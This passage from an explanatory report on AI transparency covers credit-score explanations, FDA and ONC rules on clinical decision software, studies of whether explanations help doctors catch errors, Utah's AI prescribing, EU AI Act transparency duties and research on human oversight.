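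Edwards and Veale also thought that explaining single decisions does little about unfairness to groups. In the example, the points for time at address penalise tenants and recent immigrants, who move more often. A tenant who reads that she needed seven years at one address learns the rule, but finding out how many tenants it excludes, or whether they would have repaid, takes statistics on thousands of applicants. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that do not depend on complaints, such as assessing a system's impact before using it, designing it to protect people from the start, and having outside bodies certify it.

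Their criticism is right about the limits of a single explanation, but it understates the effects of individual cases. OQ's request for her own data led to a ruling that covers every agency whose scores largely decide who gets credit, and CK's request ended a blanket secrecy rule in Austrian law. Explanations can also give regulators and journalists their first sign of a bad scoring rule. Legislators can then ban or limit the factor behind it. German law, for example, already forbids scores that rely exclusively on address data.

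Another approach is to use a score simple enough to need little explaining. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2018 that organisations should not use opaque models for important decisions when an interpretable one performs as well. Her team tested this in a competition run by the American scoring company FICO, which gave entrants real loan data and asked them to build and explain an opaque model. The team submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones. The result comes from a single tabular dataset, though most credit records are also tabular.

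In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on twelve criteria, which consumers would be able to recalculate themselves. Someone refused credit because of such a score could check the arithmetic without a lawyer, and would not depend on the agency to choose which of several true explanations to give. They could still object to the use of one of the twelve criteria.

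## Medical software: advice that a doctor can check

A doctor sees medical software's advice before she decides and can reject it, whereas a loan applicant receives the lender's explanation after the decision. American law relies heavily on the doctor's chance to reject the advice. Developers can sell some medical software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, if the doctor can check the advice for herself.

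### The independent-review test

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and riskier devices need the FDA's permission before sale. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, took some "clinical decision support" software out of the definition. In its current guidance, FDA (2026) lists four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

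1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as laboratory results, patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

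The last condition is the independent-review test. When software meets all four conditions, the FDA doesn't check whether its advice is accurate, so that check is left to the doctor.

For software to pass the test, the FDA recommends that developers state its purpose, the patients it is for and the data it needs. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and validated the software, what data they used, and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant details for each patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. The FDA does not ask for an interpretable model. It lists machine learning among the acceptable methods, and a developer may keep a formula secret if doctors get enough background to judge the advice.

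The FDA uses invented examples to show which tools pass. A tool that suggests treatments for kidney failure passes because it shows which guidelines it follows and how the patient's details match their criteria. A tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, because the doctor cannot tell which parts of the record it uses, which variables mattered most, or whether the developers tested it on separate data. A tool that ranks depression treatments fails partly because it does not give the doctor the full reports of the studies behind the ranking.

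The test thus requires something closer to a list of references than an explanation of how the model works. A doctor can compare advice with a guideline without knowing how the software produced it. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the test because the doctor doesn't have time to make this comparison.

### How the FDA's reading changed

In its September 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA also read the third condition strictly. Software that gave a single answer, a risk score or time-critical advice did not count as supporting a doctor and so remained a device. The FDA cited automation bias, since a doctor who sees one answer instead of a list is more likely to accept it without considering other information. In *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, the law firm King & Spalding objected that these limits do not appear in the Act,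 which requires only that software support or provide recommendations.

The FDA issued a looser version on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with the current one on 29 January. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment on the January revision, which is unusual for changes of this size. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA will not enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

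| Software | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks treatments and shows the basis | Exempt | Exempt |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Predicts the risk of future heart trouble from routine data | Device | Device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Predicts the risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
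| Sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection | Device | Device |
| Analyses a scan | Device | Device |
| Advises patients directly | Device | Device |

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not say at what point between "future" and "24 hours" its oversight begins. They think the FDA was sometimes too cautious about low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) plays down the change because many existing policies remain.

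Covington is right that the four conditions are the same, but more now depends on the independent-review test. In 2022 the FDA kept risk scores under its oversight partly because it doubted that doctors would question a single answer. It now leaves many of these scores to the doctor, provided she can review their basis. It also asks developers to tell her less. A "summary of the general approach" can be enough, and developers should put the most relevant information first to avoid overload. Gonzalez and Newberger had found the 2022 disclosure requirements almost impossible to meet. As with credit scores, shortening the explanation probably makes it easier to use but harder to check.

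### What users should learn, and how to test it

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint transparency principles for machine-learning devices that do need oversight. They define transparency as the degree to which a manufacturer clearly communicates appropriate information to the relevant audiences. This information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic.

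The principles, which are not binding, cover who needs the information, why they need it, what it should contain, and where, when and how to present it. The audience includes patients and hospital managers as well as doctors. The regulators want the information to appear at the point in the work where it is needed, so a warning about the software's poor performance in children should appear beside a child's result, not only in the manual.

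The FDA's main guidance on user testing, published in 2016, recommends that manufacturers watch at least 15 people from each distinct group of users carry out critical tasks under realistic conditions. Critical tasks are those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that extends this approach to the information a device gives about its output and limits. The draft says manufacturers should check whether users can find, understand and apply that information.

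Tests of this size find common problems but can miss rarer ones. If one doctor in ten misreads a risk score, a test with 15 doctors has about a 21% chance of missing the problem. Even this much testing is rarely required for exempt software, because the FDA says only that developers "may need" to run usability tests in some cases. So the claim that doctors can review the advice usually rests on the developer's own judgement.

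### The rule on health-record software

Hospitals also get predictive tools in their electronic health record software. One of the best known is a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it 63% of the time, well below the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported, and doctors reading an alert had no way to see any of these figures.

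The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes and avoid payment cuts. ONC (2024) added requirements for "decision support interventions" to the certification programme. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from January 2025 certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how its developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

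ONC has now repealed these duties. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes both the source-attribute and the risk-management requirements. The duties formally remain until the repeal takes effect on 28 December. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped 14, but it kept its plan to remove these requirements. The rule also lets developers attest that they meet the safe-design criterion instead of testing the finished product with users and reporting the results.

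Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that when ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinicians did not engage with the information. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) had compared the attributes to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal.

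Low use by clinicians is a weak reason for repeal. A busy doctor is unlikely to read 31 items about a sepsis score, but a hospital committee deciding whether to buy or switch on the score might read them once on behalf of every doctor. ONC's evidence, as reported, comes from the companies that had to supply the information. Asking hospitals whether the information had changed what they bought would have been more useful.

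Hospitals can still demand the information by contract. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that contracts and market pressure will replace many of the old requirements, and reports warnings that this shifts work from developers to hospitals. A large hospital group can probably insist on validation results, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the supplier offers.

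Software that relies on the FDA's exemption must still let doctors review the basis of its advice, a requirement that overlaps with much of what the attributes cover. But no agency checks this before the software is sold. For a score that predicts heart trouble over several years, both federal safeguards weakened in 2026. The FDA stopped enforcing the device rules in January, and ONC removed the disclosure duty in October.

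### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

The independent-review test relies on the idea that a doctor who sees the basis for advice should notice when the advice is wrong. Experiments give only limited support to that idea.

In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's inputs, their weights and its prediction, while others saw only the inputs and the same prediction. People who saw the weights of a model with only two inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as when it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the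 extra information distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some patients they saw predictions from a standard AI model, and for others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw explanations, which were X-rays that highlighted the areas that most influenced the model. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older, and its explanations highlighted areas of low bone density instead of the lungs.

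| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | up 2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanation | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | down 9.1 points |

Explanations reduced the loss of accuracy from biased models by about two percentage points, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Accuracy was about 14 points higher with a good model than with a biased one. Without explanations, the gains from good predictions and the losses from biased ones would roughly cancel out if one patient in five got a biased prediction. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may not have known what to look for. They were also answering an online survey, not treating the patients described.

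Later work has compared different kinds of explanation and found a similar pattern. In a study published in *Radiology* in late 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues asked 220 physicians to read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant spot marked on the image, and others saw similar images from past cases. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the marked spot were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw similar images. When the advice was wrong, both groups were correct only about a quarter of the time.

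In 2025 a Korean team led by Sujeong Hur measured how far 63 doctors changed their decisions about blood products for surgery after seeing a model's advice, on a scale from 0 (ignored the advice) to 1 (adopted it fully). The average was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a chart of the factors behind it, and 0.73 when the chart came with an explanation in clinical language. This large increase in acceptance would improve care if the advice were good, but the measure does not distinguish doctors the explanation informed from those it merely persuaded.

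Training may not protect doctors from wrong advice either. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. All the physicians worked through six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians had an average diagnostic score of 73%, against 85% for the others. The trial was small and did not compare advice with and without explanations.

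A 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues suggests that better explanations might include sources. When 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model, explanations made them rely on its answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The participants were not doctors, but the finding fits the FDA's examples, in which software passes by naming the guideline or study behind its advice. A doctor can check a source independently of the model, but a highlighted X-ray or a fluent paragraph comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

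Explanations should help doctors calibrate their trust, but in these studies they mostly raised reliance on good and bad advice alike. The planted errors were much more frequent than a good model's errors would be in practice, so the losses look larger than they would be in a hospital. But doctors who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one, as pilots may with a reliable autopilot.

### The case for accuracy over explanation

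If explanations rarely help doctors catch mistakes, regulators could demand proof that the software works and worry less about why. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this approach in 2019 on the grounds that medicine often relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Medical theories are also often wrong, so a plausible account of why a treatment works is poor evidence that it does. London concluded that requiring explanations could deprive patients of more accurate tools, and that regulators should instead require validation for a specific use.

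The history of medicine supports the second point. In the 1980s, many doctors gave patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack because they reasonably believed these heartbeats led to sudden death. A large American trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised the explanations themselves in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. A highlighted area on a chest X-ray shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not which feature in it. The feature could be the shadow of an infection, the outline of a rib or a mark left by the scanner. Doctors tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. The researchers thought such methods could help developers find faults in a model, but could not reassure anybody about its output for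 a single patient. They recommended thorough validation instead, including on patients from other hospitals.

Cynthia Rudin agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable but draws the opposite conclusion. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued that an explanation added afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. For high-stakes decisions, she would replace opaque models with interpretable ones such as 2HELPS2B, a score she helped develop to estimate the risk of seizures in very ill patients. Doctors add up points for six features, most of them visible in a recording of brain activity, and the name helps them remember which ones.

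A case from the 1990s shows how Rudin's approach can catch errors that accuracy tests can miss. Researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could send those at low risk home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model had learned from the same records that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma patients had died less often because hospitals treated them as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home based on the model's prediction would have put them in danger. The researchers could not tell what similar patterns the neural network had learned, so they did not use it. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a newer interpretable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones and made the asthma pattern visible, so that doctors could remove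 it.

The asthma rule would have done well in tests on past records, because it was true of those records. London would presumably reply that validation has to measure what happens to patients when doctors use the software, as a trial would. Most developers of decision support do not currently meet that requirement, and a trial would have found the fault only after some patients had been harmed.

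Rudin's proposal also has limits. Short point scores suit records with a few dozen meaningful entries. For scans and free text, the most accurate models are generally deep networks, although her team has built image networks that compare parts of a new scan with parts of known cases. The apartment experiments also suggest that a doctor who can read a model may not spot its mistakes. The researchers who found the asthma rule were looking for faults and had plenty of time. Interpretability is probably more useful to developers, hospital committees and regulators than to the doctor using the software, which is a reason to require it before sale instead of relying on it at the bedside. For the doctor, validation results and sources she can look up seem more useful than an account of the model's reasoning.

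### When no doctor decides

In January 2026, Utah began letting AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor deciding each case. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. In October, as Becker's Hospital Review reported, the state allowed another company, Nolla Health, to issue new prescriptions for acne from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

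Software that prescribes on its own cannot pass the independent-review test, because no professional reviews the advice before the patient acts on it. Under the FDA's guidance, software that advises patients directly is a device. Utah can waive its own rules on who may prescribe but cannot change that federal definition. The FDA might still not require a company to seek permission, since the agency often chooses not to enforce its rules against software it considers low-risk.

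The FDA has started to consider what should replace the doctor's review. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use the kind of model behind chatbots. The paper states that it is neither draft guidance nor a proposal. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scale of autonomy that runs from giving information, such as a risk score, to acting alone, such as by prescribing. The agency would weigh a device's autonomy against the harm an incorrect output could do. It also asks whether advice to patients is any less directive when it includes a suggestion to talk to a doctor.

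The FDA might test the competence of such a device much as medical schools and licensing boards test doctors, instead of examining how it reasons. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) outlines two stages, in which the developer would first measure the device's clinical knowledge, safety and communication on standard tests, and then confirm its performance on real or realistic cases. This is close to London's position that validation can provide assurance that explanation cannot. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the approach has no track record.

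Utah's staged review, which resembles the supervision of a newly qualified doctor, can catch only fairly common errors. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be about a 61% chance that the first 500 contained none. The weekly sample would find such errors slowly, and only if reviewers recognised them. Limiting the software to renewals and skin treatments probably improves safety more than the reviews do, because it limits the harm that a missed error can cause.

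Patients can do some of the checking, but not the part that doctors do under the independent-review test. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The three chatbots tested named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when working alone. People using those chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Part of the problem was that chatbot users left out details the chatbots needed. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

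A patient renewing a prescription can rarely judge whether the software has chosen the right dose, but she knows things about herself that may be missing from the record. Before renewing a blood pressure drug, the software could show her the medicines, allergies and recent readings it is relying on and ask her to correct them. She might notice that the list leaves out a tablet another clinic gave her last month.

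## The EU AI Act: duties to inform, instruct and explain

In the United States, sepsis scores, loan refusals and chatbots fall under separate rules. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, covers them all in one law and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and attaches a long list of duties to those it classes as high-risk, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. For chatbots and programs that generate text, pictures, sound or video, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content.

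Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A job applicant assessed by the system is neither, so she can expect only what the Act requires the provider or deployer to give her.

### A hiring tool under the Act

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and scores each one from 0 to 100. A retail chain uses it to hire a warehouse planner. The tool includes a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. Of 400 applicants, a recruiter interviews ten. She rejects a woman whose application scored 41.

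This tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example, and draft guidelines from May 2026 include shortlisting, grading, ranking and testing candidates. A provider can avoid this classification if its system only does preparatory work. Mondaq reports that, under the draft, a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role and does not count as preparatory. Software that finds the relevant page of a CV for the recruiter might therefore avoid the classification, but software that scores the CV would not.

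| Article | Who must act | What it means for the hiring tool | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Software company | The tool keeps automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Software company | The recruiter gets usable instructions and can interpret a score | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Software company | The recruiter can question, override and stop the tool | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Retail chain | It appoints a competent overseer and tells applicants about the tool | 2 December 2027 |
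| 50 | Both | Applicants learn that the chatbot is a machine, and AI-generated content carries marks or labels | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Retail chain | It explains the decision to a rejected applicant who asks | 2 August 2026, but without practical effect yet |

Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must serve purposes such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use, but the Act sets minimum contents only for systems that use faces or other bodily traits to identify people at a distance. A software company could therefore argue that times and error messages are enough. To check the rejection, an investigator would need the application as the tool read it, the software version, the score and a record of what the recruiter did next. The company and the chain must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the evidence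 may be gone if an applicant learns a year later that the tool marked down career breaks.

Under Article 13, deployers of a high-risk AI system must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear. They cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A recruiter who sees that an applicant scored 41, for example, needs to know whether that means a 41% chance of doing well in the job, a place above 41% of applicants or simply 41 points. The article does not require an interpretable model, and the provider has to describe how the system can explain its output only "where applicable".

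Under Article 14, the interface must let the person overseeing the system understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose someone with the competence, training and authority for the job, and to support them.

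A stop button matters less in recruitment than in a car, because a bad score does no harm until somebody acts on it. The recruiter's time matters more, since six hours for 400 applications leaves her 54 seconds for each, and she will probably read only the ones at the top. The woman who scored 41 then gets no human review, even though the interface gives the recruiter everything needed to review her application.

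### What the applicant hears

Before the decision, the chain must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This duty, also in Article 26, may matter most to the applicant, because without it she has little reason to ask for an explanation. The duty does not apply until December 2027.

Article 50 already requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, such as the chatbot, no later than their first interaction with it, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation that develops a chatbot under its own brand counts as a provider. A retail chain that puts its own name on the recruitment assistant may therefore have to give the notice itself.

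The article requires providers of generative systems to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must label deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

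If the chain uses AI to generate a video of its chief executive welcoming applicants, it has to label the video as AI-generated. If it uses a language model to write the rejection letter, the model's provider has to mark the text as AI-generated in a machine-readable format, but the chain does not have to tell the woman who receives the letter, because it is not published. She may know that she chatted with a machine but not that a machine scored her or wrote to her.

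Deployers must also tell people about their use of systems that read emotions or sort people by bodily traits. This duty hardly arises for the hiring tool, because the Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has been in force since February 2025 and the Commission's guidelines apply it to recruitment. The ban therefore covers software that rates an applicant's nervousness on video.

### Whether Article 86 has effect yet

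Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in the decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt.

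The AI Act's right to an explanation does not require a solely automated decision, unlike the right that the EU's highest court found in the GDPR. It should therefore cover a job applicant whose recruiter considered the software's score and agreed with it. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant rejected by software alone would still use the GDPR.

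The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, the date given in an Austrian consumer manual (Sozialministerium, 2025). However, in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission told national officials in December 2025 that Article 86 "may already apply" but has no practical effect. The Commission wanted to postpone the part of the Act that contains the rule classifying systems as high-risk. Until that rule applies, no system counts as high-risk, so nobody has to provide an explanation.

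The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed that part of the Act, as the Commission had proposed. A rejected applicant could still argue that a CV-scoring tool is high-risk because Annex III lists hiring software, and the Commission's slides do not bind a court. The argument is weak because Annex III takes its effect from the postponed rule. In practice, the woman in the example will have to wait until 2 December 2027.

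She may have to wait longer, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 regulation clarifies that if one unit is sold before then, every later unit of the same type and model is exempt too. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it can go on selling the tool for years without meeting Articles 12 to 14. The exemption covers operators, including deployers, and is worded to apply to the whole Act, so it seems to remove the right to an explanation as well. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

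Frequent updates may narrow this loophole, since a company that retrains its model every few months will find it harder to claim that the design hasn't changed. But the exemption rewards companies for rushing tools out before the deadline and then leaving them unchanged, even when a change would make them easier to oversee.

BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation required by Article 86 should let people recognise breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight, and complain to an authority. It wants deployers to explain without being asked, to give reasons promptly when they refuse to explain, and to follow Commission guidelines on the article.

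An explanation such as "the software scored you 41 because it found no experience with stock-control systems, and our recruiter agreed" would help the applicant correct an error if she has that experience, but she would not learn from it that the software company had never tested the tool on people over 50. BEUC hopes that explanations could reveal biased data or poor validation, but that information is mostly in the software company's test records. The chain may not have those records, just as the German banks did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. How well the chain can explain a rejection depends on how much the software company disclosed under Article 13.

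### Guidelines, the code and the missing standards

The Commission approved guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, 13 days before the duties took effect on 2 August. Formal adoption had to wait for translations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are meant to help national authorities apply the duties uniformly and help companies work out which duties apply to them. Reed Smith notes that companies do not have to label deepfakes or mark content made before 2 August.

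A code of practice covers how to mark and label content that AI has generated or altered. Six independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. It has one part for providers and another for deployers, and it separates measures the law requires from voluntary ones. It also offers deployers free icons. Agence Europe describes one for deepfakes, one for content generated entirely by AI, and one for content partly altered by AI.

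According to Morais Leitão, the Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, judged the code adequate in early July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of that month. Signing is optional, but the duties also apply to organisations that don't sign. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate that they comply, though it gives them no legal presumption of compliance.

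In a 2025 study of 50 widely used image generators, Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and only 18% had visible deepfake labels. The 2026 regulation gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking if their systems were on the market before 2 August, so that deadline has only just passed.

Companies are still waiting for technical standards for Articles 12 to 14. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It could specify what a hiring tool's log must contain, or how to test whether a recruiter can interpret a score. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to shorten their procedures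 for the most delayed drafts, hoping to have them ready by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the Commission is preparing guidelines to fill the gap.

### Who enforces Article 50

Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

Member states had to designate enforcement authorities by August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written around the time the duties took effect, found that only a few countries had notified the Commission of the single contact point that the Act requires. It named Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, and three more countries whose choice was not yet final. In most of the EU, an applicant who suspected they were dealing with an undisclosed chatbot would have struggled to find out where to report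 it.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another firm in its corporate group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would normally supervise a chatbot that a model developer offers under its own name, while a national authority would normally supervise the hiring tool if the company built it on another developer's model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions and name the companies.

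No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 50 in the first four months. Many authorities were still setting themselves up, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about whether companies comply.

### The argument over the delay

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 in areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The 2026 regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Aircraft and cars follow their own safety laws, and regulators are to add similar requirements to those laws, as EASA proposes for aviation. Machinery, which includes many robots, now follows the same approach.

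The official reason for the delay, given in the regulation's preamble, is that the standards, the national authorities and the bodies that assess products were not ready in time. Without them, companies would have spent heavily to meet requirements that were still imprecise, and different countries would probably have interpreted those requirements differently. A small hiring-software firm, for example, could have paid for logs and test reports in 2026 and then learned that the standard required something else.

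The Commission had proposed to start the rules once it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with the later dates as a backstop. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. As Paul Weiss observes, this gives businesses more certainty, but the deadlines will apply whether or not the standards exist.

Armangau (2025) reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted that the EU was retreating from rules it had adopted only a year earlier. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, including those on transparency.

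The strongest objection to the delay seems to be that the reasons for it fit some duties much better than others. A standard helps an engineer design a log or an accuracy test, but a retail chain doesn't need one to tell job applicants that software scores them or to explain a rejection. The Commission told national officials that the standards are voluntary and that providers can comply without them. Legislators could have started the classification rule, the notice to applicants and the Article 86 right to an explanation on time while postponing the engineering requirements. Companies would have replied that they cannot explain a tool whose provider has not yet documented it. That is partly true, but the GDPR already expects them to explain fully automated decisions.

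Legislators also softened the "AI literacy" duty, which already applied. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Providers and deployers now have to support the development of that literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. The stricter rule on competent overseers for high-risk systems remains, but it applies only from December 2027.

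### Whether people can do the overseeing

Article 14 assumes that a trained person with a good interface will notice and correct a system's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that most people cannot provide the oversight required. In the experiments he reviewed, people followed incorrect algorithmic advice, overrode correct advice, and could not judge how reliable the algorithms were. Explanations and training did not reliably help.

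Green's second criticism is that oversight rules can do harm. An agency can justify buying a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person takes the blame when the check fails. In the example, the retail chain could blame the recruiter for missing a good applicant, although the chain gave her 54 seconds. Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review this justification before anyone used the system.

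Besides human oversight under Article 14, the AI Act requires risk management, suitable data and appropriate accuracy, so a provider cannot lawfully sell a poor hiring tool on the ground that a recruiter will correct it. These requirements answer part of Green's second charge, but they do not show that the recruiter can correct the tool's errors.

The best evidence that people can sometimes recognise a system's errors comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had information that the software lacked, such as what the caller had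 said. A recruiter who reads the same CV as the tool has no such extra information.

Newer studies mostly support Green. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. For oversight, this suggests that people add most where they have skill or information that the AI lacks.

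In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington had 528 people screen job applicants with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases. Not all the participants were recruiters, and no real jobs were at stake. But researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre found something similar with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Overseers were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one.

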